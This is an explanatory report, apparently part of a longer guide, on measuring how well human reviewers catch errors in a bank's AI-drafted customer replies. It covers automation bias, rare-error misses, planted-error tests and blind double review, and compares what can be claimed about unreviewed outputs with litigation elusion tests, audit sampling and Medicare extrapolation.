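*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of them. If the bank's reviewers caught 30% of the 600 errors in flagged replies, 420 would reach customers instead of 120. This result is a good reason for the bank to measure its own catch rate, which can't be inferred from one experiment on medical messages.

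### Deferring to the system

One explanation is automation bias, or over-reliance on the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two experiments on it in *TechDispatch #2/2025*. The first, published in 2023, had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with a suggested rating from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too.

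In the second study, from 2021, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. Their choices got worse when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. A bank that adds an explanation to each draft reply should therefore test whether it helps reviewers find errors or makes wrong replies more convincing.

Both experiments predate most office use of language models, and neither involved checking a written draft. The 2025 result on patient messages suggests that the problem remains, although the physicians may also have missed errors for other reasons.

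A better model can also make its reviewers less careful. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes an experiment in which people checked boxes that a mock model had drawn around supposed targets in images. As the model became more accurate, people worked faster and made fewer mistakes overall, but they also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong item. If the bank improves its model, it can't assume that last year's catch rate still applies.

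### Missing rare errors

People often miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

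*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) supports this result. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals, such as radiologists and security officers, did not differ reliably from novices.

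Signal detection theory separates ability from reluctance. It treats each item as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence of an error, which the reviewer compares with a personal threshold. If *d′* measures how well the evidence separates wrong replies from correct ones, *c* measures the reviewer's reluctance to report, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, then

catch rate = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

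Suppose a reviewer has a *d′* of 2.5. With no reluctance to object (*c* = 0), the reviewer catches 89% of errors and wrongly rejects 11% of correct replies. If *c* rises to 0.7, the reviewer catches 71% of errors and wrongly rejects 2.6% of correct replies. The reviewer still knows as much about the bank's fees but needs more evidence before objecting.

This kind of reluctance could lower the catch rate in the bank's unflagged replies, where errors are much rarer than in flagged ones. Reviewers may also miss rare kinds of error in a queue with many ordinary ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for illegal items in a game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who finds wrong fees every day could still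 overlook the one reply with the wrong account details for a house sale.

The size of the effect at a bank is uncertain. Nearly all of this research is about searching images. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when people learned after every item whether they had been right, and few reviewers get that feedback at work. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern in data labelling, which is closer to the bank's task.

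Reviewers may also miss errors because their attention wanders. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, based on 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. The EDPS warns that vigilance declines over time when a system rarely fails. The bank can check for fatigue by comparing the catch rate in the first and last hours of a shift.

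### Fluent text and missing information

Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that people tend to judge text that is easy to process as true, and that language models write fluently whether or not they are right. An employee who doesn't understand a fee may write a vague or hesitant reply, which warns the reviewer, but a model can state the wrong fee as clearly as the right one.

The evidence is mixed on whether omissions are harder to catch than factual errors. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that omissions were hard to catch in simulations of clinical note-taking, perhaps because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. But the physicians who reviewed patient messages in 2025 caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The bank should test both kinds, for example by removing the deadline from one correct reply and changing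 it in another.

### Too little time or authority

The best evidence on time pressure comes from patent offices. Research that Naito cites found that when promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. If the bank cut review from five minutes to two, its reviewers might similarly check less and approve more bad replies. Approval is already the quicker choice, because reviewers can approve a reply without giving a reason but have to explain or rewrite one they reject.

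A reviewer who spots an error also needs to be able to act on it. The EDPS lists several common assumptions about overseers that often turn out to be wrong, including the assumption that they can act on the errors they find. The table gives four of these assumptions, with the EDPS's examples and a check the bank could make for each.

| Assumption | What happened | What the bank could check |
|---|---|---|
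| Staff can override the system | Advisers at Poland's employment service could change how an algorithm classified job seekers, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned changes | Whether managers question rejections more than approvals |
| Reviewers share the purpose of the review | Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because of targets for volume | Whether reviewers' targets count only replies per hour |
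| Reviewers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret scores for the risk of domestic violence | Whether reviewers classify the same sample errors in the same way |
| People can make up for a weak system | Many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology | The model's error rate before anyone reviews its replies |

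Overseers who have the authority to object may also use it badly. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A bank's reviewers might feel similar pressure to refuse hardship relief that costs the bank money.

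### Comparing people, AI and both together

The EDPS also questions the assumption that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis and the largest early test of that assumption. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

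On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on who was better at the task:

| Better alone | Combination compared with the better one |
|---|---|
| People | 0.46 standard deviations better |
| AI | 0.54 standard deviations worse |

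Two tasks from the same experiments show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, but people who saw the AI's answer were right only 69% of the time. In classifying bird images, AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

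The experiments mostly predate current language models, but the same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the second comparison, and the researchers' own checks on the AI agents' work were small.

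These averages don't show that review is useless, because in most of the first set of experiments a person made the whole decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, whereas a bank reviewer checks a finished reply and can look things up. The results do suggest that the bank should ask what its reviewers know that the model doesn't. A reviewer with today's price list has an advantage over a model with last year's, but a reviewer who relies on memory may not.

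### The argument that oversight gives false assurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can therefore make things worse. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the assumption that a person will catch its mistakes, and if that person misses them, the agency and the vendor can blame the person.

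Green would require the agency to justify the algorithm first, then produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. Under this approach, the bank would test whether reviewers can find errors in hardship decisions before it launches the system, rather than cite the reviewers' presence as a reason to launch it.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, acknowledge that overseers may trust the system too much or lack time and knowledge, but still consider it preferable to have human oversight as an extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. They also value oversight because someone can answer for the decision and take a person's circumstances into account. A hardship reviewer who notices that an applicant has just lost a partner may do something useful even if the reviewer catches only a small share of ordinary errors.

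The EDPS similarly says that oversight can work if overseers can intervene, have the information they need, have real authority and intend to reduce the risks. It also says that oversight should complement a sound system, not make up for a bad one.

Some evidence suggests that review can work very well. *For the record* cites a result in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But errors were common in those drafts, and clinicians can check notes of their own consultations against memory. The bank's reviewers rarely find errors in unflagged replies, and they weren't there when the customer had the problem.

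Attempts to eliminate the low-prevalence effect by design have been less successful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues that tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that screeners found no more targets when test cases were inserted than when two people screened each case.

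Warnings about AI error may reduce automation bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI system in a simulated medical task, but the participants weren't experts.

Green is therefore right that requiring review is no evidence that review works. But reviewers can catch some errors, and they seem to do best when errors are fairly common and they have a better source of information than the model has. The bank has to measure whether a particular team is good enough.

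### Planting known errors

The bank's ordinary reviews can't provide the catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. An expert could recheck unflagged replies, but 1,000 of them would typically contain only about four errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a natural sample with two defects, where a single miss changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

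The bank can instead plant errors. Someone outside the review team takes correct replies, introduces one material error into each, and puts them in the queue. Software must keep every planted error from reaching a customer. Reviewers should know that the bank runs such tests, but not when or in which replies.

Airport security uses a similar system, Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional weapons and other threats to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners find out immediately whether they caught each one, so the system both trains and tests them.

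The planted errors should resemble real ones. The best source is errors the bank has already found in random samples or complaints, rewritten for a different customer. *Counting the Bandages* planted several types of wrong figure in AI-written financial summaries, including figures from an earlier period, figures from another company and figures with transposed digits. The bank's equivalents could be last year's fee, the fee for a different card and a mistyped amount. The bank should also plant omissions, and answers that are accurate but don't address the customer's question.

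Even a varied set of planted errors may not match the mix of real ones. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and warns in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) that nobody knows how the distribution of those errors compares with that of errors in real papers. Suppose the bank plants 30 wrong figures and 20 omissions, and reviewers catch all of the wrong figures but only half of the omissions. The overall catch rate is 80%. If three-quarters of real errors are omissions, reviewers who catch errors at the same rates for each type would catch only about 63% of real errors.

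Planting errors also raises the error rate, which can make reviewers more alert. If the bank adds 50 planted errors to a sample of 1,000 unflagged replies, the error rate in that sample rises from about 0.4% to 5%, and the test will probably overstate the normal catch rate. If the bank mixes the sample with the 5,000 flagged replies in one queue, the planted errors raise the queue's error rate only from about 10% to 11%.

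### What 40 out of 50 means

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval (two-sided, exact binomial) from about 66% to 90%. The bank's flagged replies contain 600 errors a month, so reviewers could plausibly miss anywhere from 60 to about 200 of them.

A larger test narrows the range. If reviewers caught 160 of 200 planted errors, the interval would be about 74% to 85%. The extra 150 reviews would cost $600, and staff would need time to write the planted errors. The bank could spread the reviews over several months if the model and the team stayed the same.

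Small tests are a poor way to compare individual reviewers. Someone who catches 16 of 20 errors could have a true catch rate from 56% to 94%. A manager who disciplines the lowest scorer after one such test may be punishing someone for bad luck, and reviewers who fear the test may start rejecting anything doubtful. The bank should therefore also record how often reviewers reject correct replies.

### Blind second review

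Planted errors only test whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. To test reviewers on real errors, the bank can have two people review the same replies without seeing each other's verdicts. A third person then settles any disagreements and checks the errors that both reported.

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each read the same 500 flagged replies. Ana finds 48 real errors, Ben finds 45, and 36 of these are the same. Of the 45 errors that Ben found, Ana also found 36, so her estimated catch rate is 36/45, or 80%. Ben's is 36/48, or 75%. The estimated total number of errors is

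48 × 45 / 36 = 60

Together they found 57, which suggests that both missed about three.

This calculation assumes that Ana's misses are unrelated to Ben's. If both rely on the same outdated price list, they will both approve the same wrong fees, and the method can't count those errors. With 20 such errors, the true total would be 80 and Ana's real catch rate only 60%. In *Errors in visual search*, people missed clearly visible targets almost at random, but they missed more of the hard-to-see ones consistently. A second reviewer will therefore probably find many errors the first missed through carelessness, but fewer of those that are hard to recognise. As with an AI judge, a separate source of facts should help.

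The way the bank combines reviewers' verdicts also affects how many errors it catches. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports that adding more people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not when individuals missed more than half of the targets. If three reviewers each independently catch 40% of errors and the majority decides, the group catches 35%. If any one of them can stop a reply, the group catches 78%, but it will also stop more correct replies.

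For hardship decisions, the bank can use blind review to look for automation bias. Reviewers could decide a random 200 of the 2,000 applications before seeing the system's recommendations. If they agree with the system on 85% of those applications but on 98% of the ones where they see the recommendation first, the recommendation is probably influencing them. A third person would have to check the cases to tell whether that influence makes decisions better or worse.

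### Comparing reviews with later outcomes

The bank should also trace complaints, refunds and reversed decisions back to the reviewer's verdict. If 12 approved replies later turn out to contain a material error, reviewers missed at least 12 errors that month. They caught 480, so their catch rate was at most about 98%.

That limit is weak because most customers never report an error. Outcomes are more informative when they eventually become known for everyone, as with cancers that appear between two screenings. At the bank, outcomes are mainly useful for revealing kinds of error that neither the reviewers nor the people planting errors had thought of. These can then be added to the next test.

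### Override rates and review times

Firms often cite the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, because software records it automatically. A very low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, or that the system is nearly always right. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That could reflect excessive deference, but if 2% of the bank's hardship decisions were wrong, a perfect reviewer would still agree with the system 98% of the time.

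A higher override rate doesn't necessarily mean better review. Suppose 600 of 5,000 flagged replies contain errors, and a reviewer catches 80% of those and wrongly rejects 2% of the correct replies. The reviewer rejects 568 replies in total, an override rate of 11.4%. Rejecting 568 replies at random would give the same override rate but catch only about 68 of the 600 errors.

Edits are just as hard to interpret. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots edited nearly all AI-drafted replies before sending them. The drafts were generally longer than the clinicians' own messages, so many of the edits may just have shortened them. A reviewer can also edit the wording of every reply and still miss an error such as a wrong fee.

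A change in the catch rate can also mislead managers. If the bank's catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, reviewers would report 240 errors a month in flagged replies instead of 480, and on a dashboard it would look as though the model had improved.

Review times have similar problems. A reviewer who approves a 250-word reply in five seconds can't have read it, so very short times are worth investigating. But a one-minute review may be careful if the reply is simple, and a ten-minute review may include an unrelated phone call. A minimum review time is unlikely to solve the problem, since forcing people to slow down in laboratory experiments didn't help them find rare targets. For both measures, the useful comparison is between replies with planted errors and replies known to be correct. A good reviewer rejects most of the replies with errors and few of the correct ones.

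### Reading fewer outputs carefully or all of them quickly

A firm with limited staff could also have reviewers glance at every output. With 417 hours a month, the bank's reviewers could spend five minutes on each of 5,000 replies or 15 seconds on each of 100,000. The catch rates in this table are assumptions.

| Replies read | Time for each | Catch rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 flagged | 5 minutes | 80% | 480 |
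| 5,000 flagged | 5 minutes | 30% | 180 |
| 5,000 at random | 5 minutes | 80% | 40 |
| All 100,000 | 15 seconds | 30% | 300 |
| All 100,000 | 15 seconds | 10% | 100 |

If careful reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the replies they read, a quick look at every reply would have to catch more than 48% of all errors to do better than a careful reading of only the flagged replies. That seems unlikely, since physicians reviewing patient messages caught only a quarter to a third. But if careful reviewers at the bank also caught 30%, a quick look would only need to catch more than 18%. Without a flag, even a poor quick look at every reply could catch more errors than a careful reading of a random sample.

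The quick option has other drawbacks. If reviewers wrongly rejected 1% of the 99,000 correct replies, the bank would rewrite 990 replies unnecessarily. Reviewers would also find an error in fewer than one reply in a hundred, and people tend to miss the largest share of errors when errors are rare.

No published experiment seems to compare careful review of fewer outputs with quicker review of more, using the same total hours. The patent research suggests that cutting time per item makes review worse, but it doesn't show how many more items reviewers would have to check to make up for that. On balance, the evidence favours careful review of fewer outputs, provided a good flag selects them. A random sample also needs careful reading, because a low catch rate makes its estimate of the error rate much less precise.

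A quick check can still be worthwhile if it covers only amounts and dates, because reviewers can compare these with the bank's records no matter how convincing the rest of the reply sounds. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though this was only a correlation. The bank could have software check the amounts and dates against its records and leave reviewers to judge whether the reply answers the customer's question.

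Reviews of hardship decisions can't be shortened as much. Spending two minutes on each of the 2,000 decisions would take 67 hours a month instead of 500, but a reviewer could hardly read the application in two minutes, so the bank would struggle to show meaningful human involvement in any of them.

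## Stating what can be claimed about outputs nobody reviewed

Better reviewers improve only the replies they read. In a month when the bank's reviewers read all 5,000 flagged replies and 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged ones, nobody reads the other 94,000. An auditor, a regulator or a customer may still ask whether those replies were compliant.

### A separate answer for each meaning of "compliant"

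If the question is about content, the bank can answer with an error rate. Its reviewers reported 4 errors in the random sample of 1,000. After allowing for the errors they miss, the bank estimates that about 0.5% of unflagged replies are wrong, with an upper bound of about 1.5%. Because the sample was random, these figures also apply to the replies nobody read.

The results of sampled review don't show that any particular unreviewed reply is correct. The bank could say that a given reply has a 99.5% chance of being right, but that figure depends on which group it puts the reply in. If 10% of unflagged replies about dispute deadlines are wrong, a customer who received one had a one in ten chance of a wrong answer, whatever the average for other topics.

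No person reviewed any of the 94,000 replies, and an error-free sample wouldn't change that. This is usually lawful for general replies, but it is a breach for a decision that the law reserves for a person. Someone did read the 1,000 sampled replies, but only after the bank had sent them. An article on Mondaq warns against using "human review" for both this kind of check and approval before sending. Reading a message after it has gone out can help detect errors, but it isn't the same control as approving it in advance.

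The bank can say it supervised the month's outputs as a whole if it has evidence that its sample, flag and complaints route worked.

Lawyers, auditors and public insurers have drawn conclusions about unread material for decades, and their rules show how far such conclusions can go.

### Unread documents in litigation

In a US lawsuit, a company may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones. Grossman and Cormack note that reading everything takes too much time and money in all but the smallest cases. Lawyers therefore use search terms or software to decide which documents to read, and presume the rest, called the null set, are irrelevant.

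An elusion test checks this presumption. The company reads a random sample of the null set, and the share of relevant documents in that sample is the elusion rate. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, a federal court ordered a sample that would come to about 2,400 documents, according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*. The test also works when software sorts the documents. eDiscovery Today's *Validation Protocol in In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2025) describes a 2018 court order that covered the whole workflow for such a review, including validation.

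A good result helps show that the company made a reasonable inquiry, as the court rules require. The company doesn't have to claim that the null set contains nothing relevant, but it normally has to hand over any relevant document it finds in the sample.

*Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent case, shows how a low elusion rate can mislead. Deal Genius reviewed 2,397 documents from its null set and found 2 relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. O2COOL then proposed a more specific search, which returned 28 documents, all relevant. The court's special master, Favro, held in his July 2023 *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* that the low rate did not settle the matter on its own. He ordered Deal Genius to review another 50 documents from a further search.

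Favro calculated that about 530 relevant documents might remain in a null set that had grown to 662,502. Deal Genius had handed over only 54 documents from the searches under test, so the searches could have missed most of the relevant documents despite the low elusion rate.

He also doubted the sample because it included none of the 28 documents. That reasoning is weak, because a random sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time, and finding 28 documents is consistent with an estimate of 530. The order was still sensible, because a random sample can estimate how many relevant documents remain but is a poor way to find them. The same is true of the bank's wrong replies.

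Favro gives 2% as an example of an elusion rate that the parties might agree to accept. That would be too high a limit for the bank, because 2% of its 95,000 unflagged replies is 1,900 errors, almost twice as many as all 100,000 replies contain.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* adds that testing only the null set can make a search look more complete than it was, and recommends also sampling the documents that people have read. At the bank, reviewers approve about 120 flagged replies that contain errors. A claim about all replies based only on the unflagged sample would miss these errors.

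The comparison with litigation fails in two ways. A company can hand over a missed document later, but a customer may already have acted on a wrong reply. The other side in a lawsuit also has lawyers with a strong reason to question the search, while most of the bank's customers don't know there is anything to question.

### Projected errors in financial audits

Auditors routinely test only some of the items in a company's accounts. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, allows this only when the cost and time of examining everything justify accepting some uncertainty, given the harm that a wrong conclusion could cause. Even then, the auditor should individually examine items that are too risky to sample, such as those where a single error could exceed the amount the auditor can tolerate. The bank's equivalent would be replies about the proceeds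 of a house sale.

An auditor who finds errors in a sample has to project them onto the items nobody examined. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor tests 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The auditor projects a total overstatement of $60,000 and compares it with the tolerable amount. The PCAOB's *AS 2810* likewise requires the auditor's best estimate of the total error, not just the errors found.

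By this standard, the bank couldn't report that no known errors remain just because it had corrected the 4 wrong replies in its sample. It would have to report its estimate of about 475 errors in unflagged replies.

The Australian auditing standard from the AUASB, which shares its wording with the international standard ISA 530, allows an auditor to treat an error in a sample as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances". The auditor must do extra work and obtain a high degree of certainty that the error doesn't represent the rest. Someone at the bank will probably argue that one of the 4 errors is such an exception. For a wrong fee, the bank would need to find the cause and show that it could not have affected other replies. Until then, the error counts as 95 replies, like any other error in the sample.

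The PCAOB also distinguishes a missing check from a wrong result. A payment with no record of the required approval may still have been properly authorised. An auditor can use one sample to test both the approvals and the amounts, but has to evaluate the two results separately.

Audit sample sizes don't transfer so easily. The PCAOB says that an auditor who finds no failures in 60 items may be able to conclude that the failure rate is below 5%. That might be enough for a test of whether staff signed a form, but a 5% error rate in the unflagged replies would mean almost 5,000 wrong answers a month.

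The larger difference is that an audit opinion concerns the accounts as a whole. An investor loses little from small errors whose total is tolerable, but a customer depends on one reply. The fact that auditors tolerate some amount of error therefore does not justify accepting some number of wronged customers.

### Extrapolated overpayments in Medicare

In Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for older people, a provider may have to repay money for claims that nobody reviewed. A government contractor reviews a sample of the provider's claims, uses it to estimate the total overpayment across all the claims, and can seek repayment of that amount.

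The U.S. Code's *Medicare Integrity Program* allows a contractor to extrapolate only if the government determines that the provider has a sustained or high level of payment error, or that documented education has failed to correct the problem. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets out the method in *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023). In most cases the contractor should demand only the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval for the overpayment, which is very likely to be less than the provider owes.

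The bank's sample gives different totals depending on who relies on it. These figures count the errors reviewers would report, before any correction for the ones they miss.

| Who relies on the sample | Cautious figure | Errors in the 95,000 unflagged replies |
|---|---|---|
| Someone demanding repayment by Medicare's method | Lower limit (90%) | About 166 |
| Someone planning next month's work | Best estimate | 380 |
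| The bank, to justify leaving replies unread | Upper bound (95%) | About 870 |

In the first and last rows, whoever relies on the sample accepts the less favourable end of the range. If a bank instead quoted the lower limit to its regulator, its customers would bear the risk that the true figure is higher.

CMS treats a claim as an overpayment if the provider can't supply the records the contractor asked for. Under that rule, poor record-keeping would raise the bank's estimated error rate even if every missing reply had been correct.

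Providers contest extrapolation. Ferrarin (2026), in *11th Circ. Backs $2.5M Medicare Audit Repayment Demand*, reports that a medical device supplier lost its challenge to the auditors' methodology in November 2026. Private insurers that run Medicare plans have had more success. In September 2025, a federal court struck down a rule that let CMS extrapolate from audits of those plans. According to Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results*, a 5% error rate in a sample could have led to a $50 million recovery on payments of $1 billion under the rule.

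According to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Appeals Humana v. Becerra* (2025), the court objected to how CMS made the rule, so the ruling has little bearing on the statistics. CMS appealed, and *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA* (Brewer, 2026) reports that the appeal judges seemed doubtful about CMS's argument in October 2026.

None of these rules covers a bank's replies to its customers. But a regulator could estimate customers' losses by extrapolating from the bank's own sample in much the same way, and the bank would find it hard to object to a method it had used itself.

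Extrapolation settles a Medicare debt without anyone needing to know which claims were wrong, because the same provider received all the payments. The bank's errors affect hundreds of different people, so if it set aside $100 for each of 380 errors, it would have $38,000 but wouldn't know whom to pay.

### The argument for a presumption of compliance

Firms have always sent letters that no supervisor read, and few people would call such a letter non-compliant for that reason alone. No law requires a person to read most of the bank's general replies. If the bank treated every unread reply as suspect, it would be wrong about at least 98% of them. Reading them all would not remove the doubt, because reviewers who catch 80% of errors would still miss about 80 of the 400. If "unreviewed" meant "non-compliant", the bank would record 94,000 violations a month, and the few hundred replies that harmed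 someone would be hard to find among them.

The bank needs a default for replies that nobody has questioned, and leaving them alone is reasonable when the error rate is low and most errors do little harm.

But the default is only a decision about what to do next, and it doesn't establish what the replies contain. Lawyers likewise leave the null set unread without certifying that it contains nothing relevant, and they may have to search it again if new evidence appears.

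### The argument against it

The bank's sample suggests that several hundred unflagged replies are wrong, so a statement that all of them are compliant contradicts the evidence. The statement would not be justified even though each reply is very likely to be correct. If each of 95,000 replies independently had a 99.5% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them were correct would be practically zero.

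A low average error rate also doesn't compensate a customer who receives a wrong reply. If the bank tells her that she has 120 days to dispute a $2,000 payment when she has 60, and she misses the deadline as a result, she loses $2,000 even if the other 94,999 replies are correct. The bank saved only $4 by not reviewing the reply she received. A presumption of compliance can also make it harder for her to get the mistake corrected, because an employee who believes that the replies are nearly always right may assume that she misread hers.

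The bank's best answer is a working complaints route. Anyone who doubts a reply can ask an employee to check it, which costs the bank only a few dollars. The employee has to check that particular reply against the facts rather than cite the average, and needs the authority to correct it and pay compensation. If the correction comes before the real deadline, the customer may lose nothing.

This does little for customers who never notice the error. The bank can rely less on customers noticing errors if it links to the official list of fees and deadlines in every reply. When a customer asks about disputing a payment, software could also send a reminder with the correct deadline from the bank's records.

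DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) comments on a checklist from the EDPS and argues that repeated successful appeals should prompt a fix to the underlying problem. If the bank upholds three complaints about wrong dispute deadlines, it should look for other customers who received the same answer but have not complained.

A limited presumption therefore seems defensible for general replies. The bank may leave an unread reply alone until the customer questions it, or until the bank finds an error that the reply may share. The presumption then ends for that reply, and someone has to check it. This is not enough protection for hardship refusals, because the law may require a person to be involved from the start and the customer may not be able to wait for a later check.

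### What follows from knowing the error rate

A firm that measures a 1% error rate in 100,000 replies it has sent knows that about 1,000 of them were wrong. The bank's figure is about 600 because it corrects some errors before sending. An estimated 475 of these are in unflagged replies, and about 120 are in flagged replies where reviewers missed the error. The bank doesn't know which customers received the wrong replies, but it can't later say that it had no reason to expect errors.

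US law requires healthcare providers to act on such knowledge. Under eCFR's *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments*, a provider generally has to return a Medicare overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, and the duty goes back six years. A provider identifies an overpayment when it "knowingly" receives or keeps the money. According to the National Law Review, "knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but not ordinary negligence.

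The rule also lets a provider that finds one overpayment suspend the deadline for up to 180 days while it investigates in good faith whether the same or a similar cause led to others. If it uses a sample to calculate the amount, it has to describe the method in its report to Medicare.

Failing to correct known errors can be expensive. National Law Review's *False Claims Act Roundup Series- Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the insurer Aetna agreed in March 2026 to pay $117.7 million over allegations that it had submitted inaccurate diagnosis codes or failed to correct them. A former auditor of those codes was partly responsible for the case. A settlement doesn't prove the allegations, but a firm should assume that the people who measure its errors may later be witnesses.

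These rules do not apply to the bank's replies, though other laws may give the bank similar duties. Two ideas from the rules are still useful. A search for past errors should follow their cause, and deliberately not looking for errors may count as knowing about them.

The second idea matters because a sample does create evidence against the firm, which will worry some managers. But a bank that stopped sampling would have no support for any claim about its unread replies, and it would probably still learn about some of the errors from complaints. If its emails showed that it had stopped to avoid knowing about errors, its position would be worse than if it had kept sampling.

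### When to search past replies

An error rate alone rarely justifies reading everything again. The bank should instead consider whether the errors share a cause, how much harm they do, and whether a correction would still help.

| What the bank finds | Reasonable response | Cost of reading at $4 a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors at the expected rate, with little harm | Correct the errors found and improve the model or flag | None beyond the sample |
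| An outdated fee in several replies | Use software to find all replies that quote it, and correct each one | $1,200 for 300 replies |
| Many wrong answers about dispute deadlines | Read every reply on the topic, starting with the deadlines that expire soonest | $8,000 for 2,000 replies |
| Serious errors that staff can't trace to particular replies | Send the correct information to everyone who might be affected | None |

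If 200 of the 2,000 replies about deadlines are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, the third response costs $50 per error found, compared with nearly $1,200 for a search of all unflagged replies. Software could reduce the cost by extracting each deadline and comparing it with the correct one.

A general notice reaches people whom the reviewers would have missed. It could read: "If you asked us about disputing a payment in October, the deadline is 60 days. Please ignore any other date we gave you." Most recipients will have had a correct reply, and the notice may worry or confuse some of them, but that is a minor harm if it helps others avoid a large loss. Where the loss has already happened, the bank also needs to offer compensation.

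The search should go back to the date the cause first appeared. If the fee changed in March and the bank finds the error in October, customers may have received wrong answers for seven months. If reviewers were using the same outdated price list and approved replies that quoted it, the bank should also correct any error rates it published for those months.

### The records that support a claim

Auditors distinguish between a control's design, its implementation and its effectiveness in practice. The article on Mondaq applies the same distinction to AI. The bank's evidence file could have three corresponding parts.

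| Part | Records | What these records can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The definition of a material error, the sampling plan, the flag's rules, the reasons for leaving other replies unread, and the name of the manager who approved them | That staff followed the plan |
| Operation | A list of all replies, how each sampled or flagged reply was selected, who read it and when, their verdict, and any change to the model or the flag | That reviewers noticed errors |
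| Effectiveness | Results of tests with planted errors, error rates with upper bounds, flag recall, upheld complaints, and corrections sent to customers | That a particular unread reply was right |

CMS requires its contractors to keep enough information for someone else to recreate the list of claims and the sample, including any random numbers they used. The bank can test its own records by having someone outside the review team try to redraw October's sample from them. If this produces a different 1,000 replies, the bank can't show that nobody replaced awkward replies with easier ones.

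The list of replies also has to be complete. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. If a software fault keeps some replies out of the log, those replies can't appear in the sample, and they may be the ones most likely to be wrong. The bank can check for missing replies by comparing the number in its log with the number its messaging system sent.

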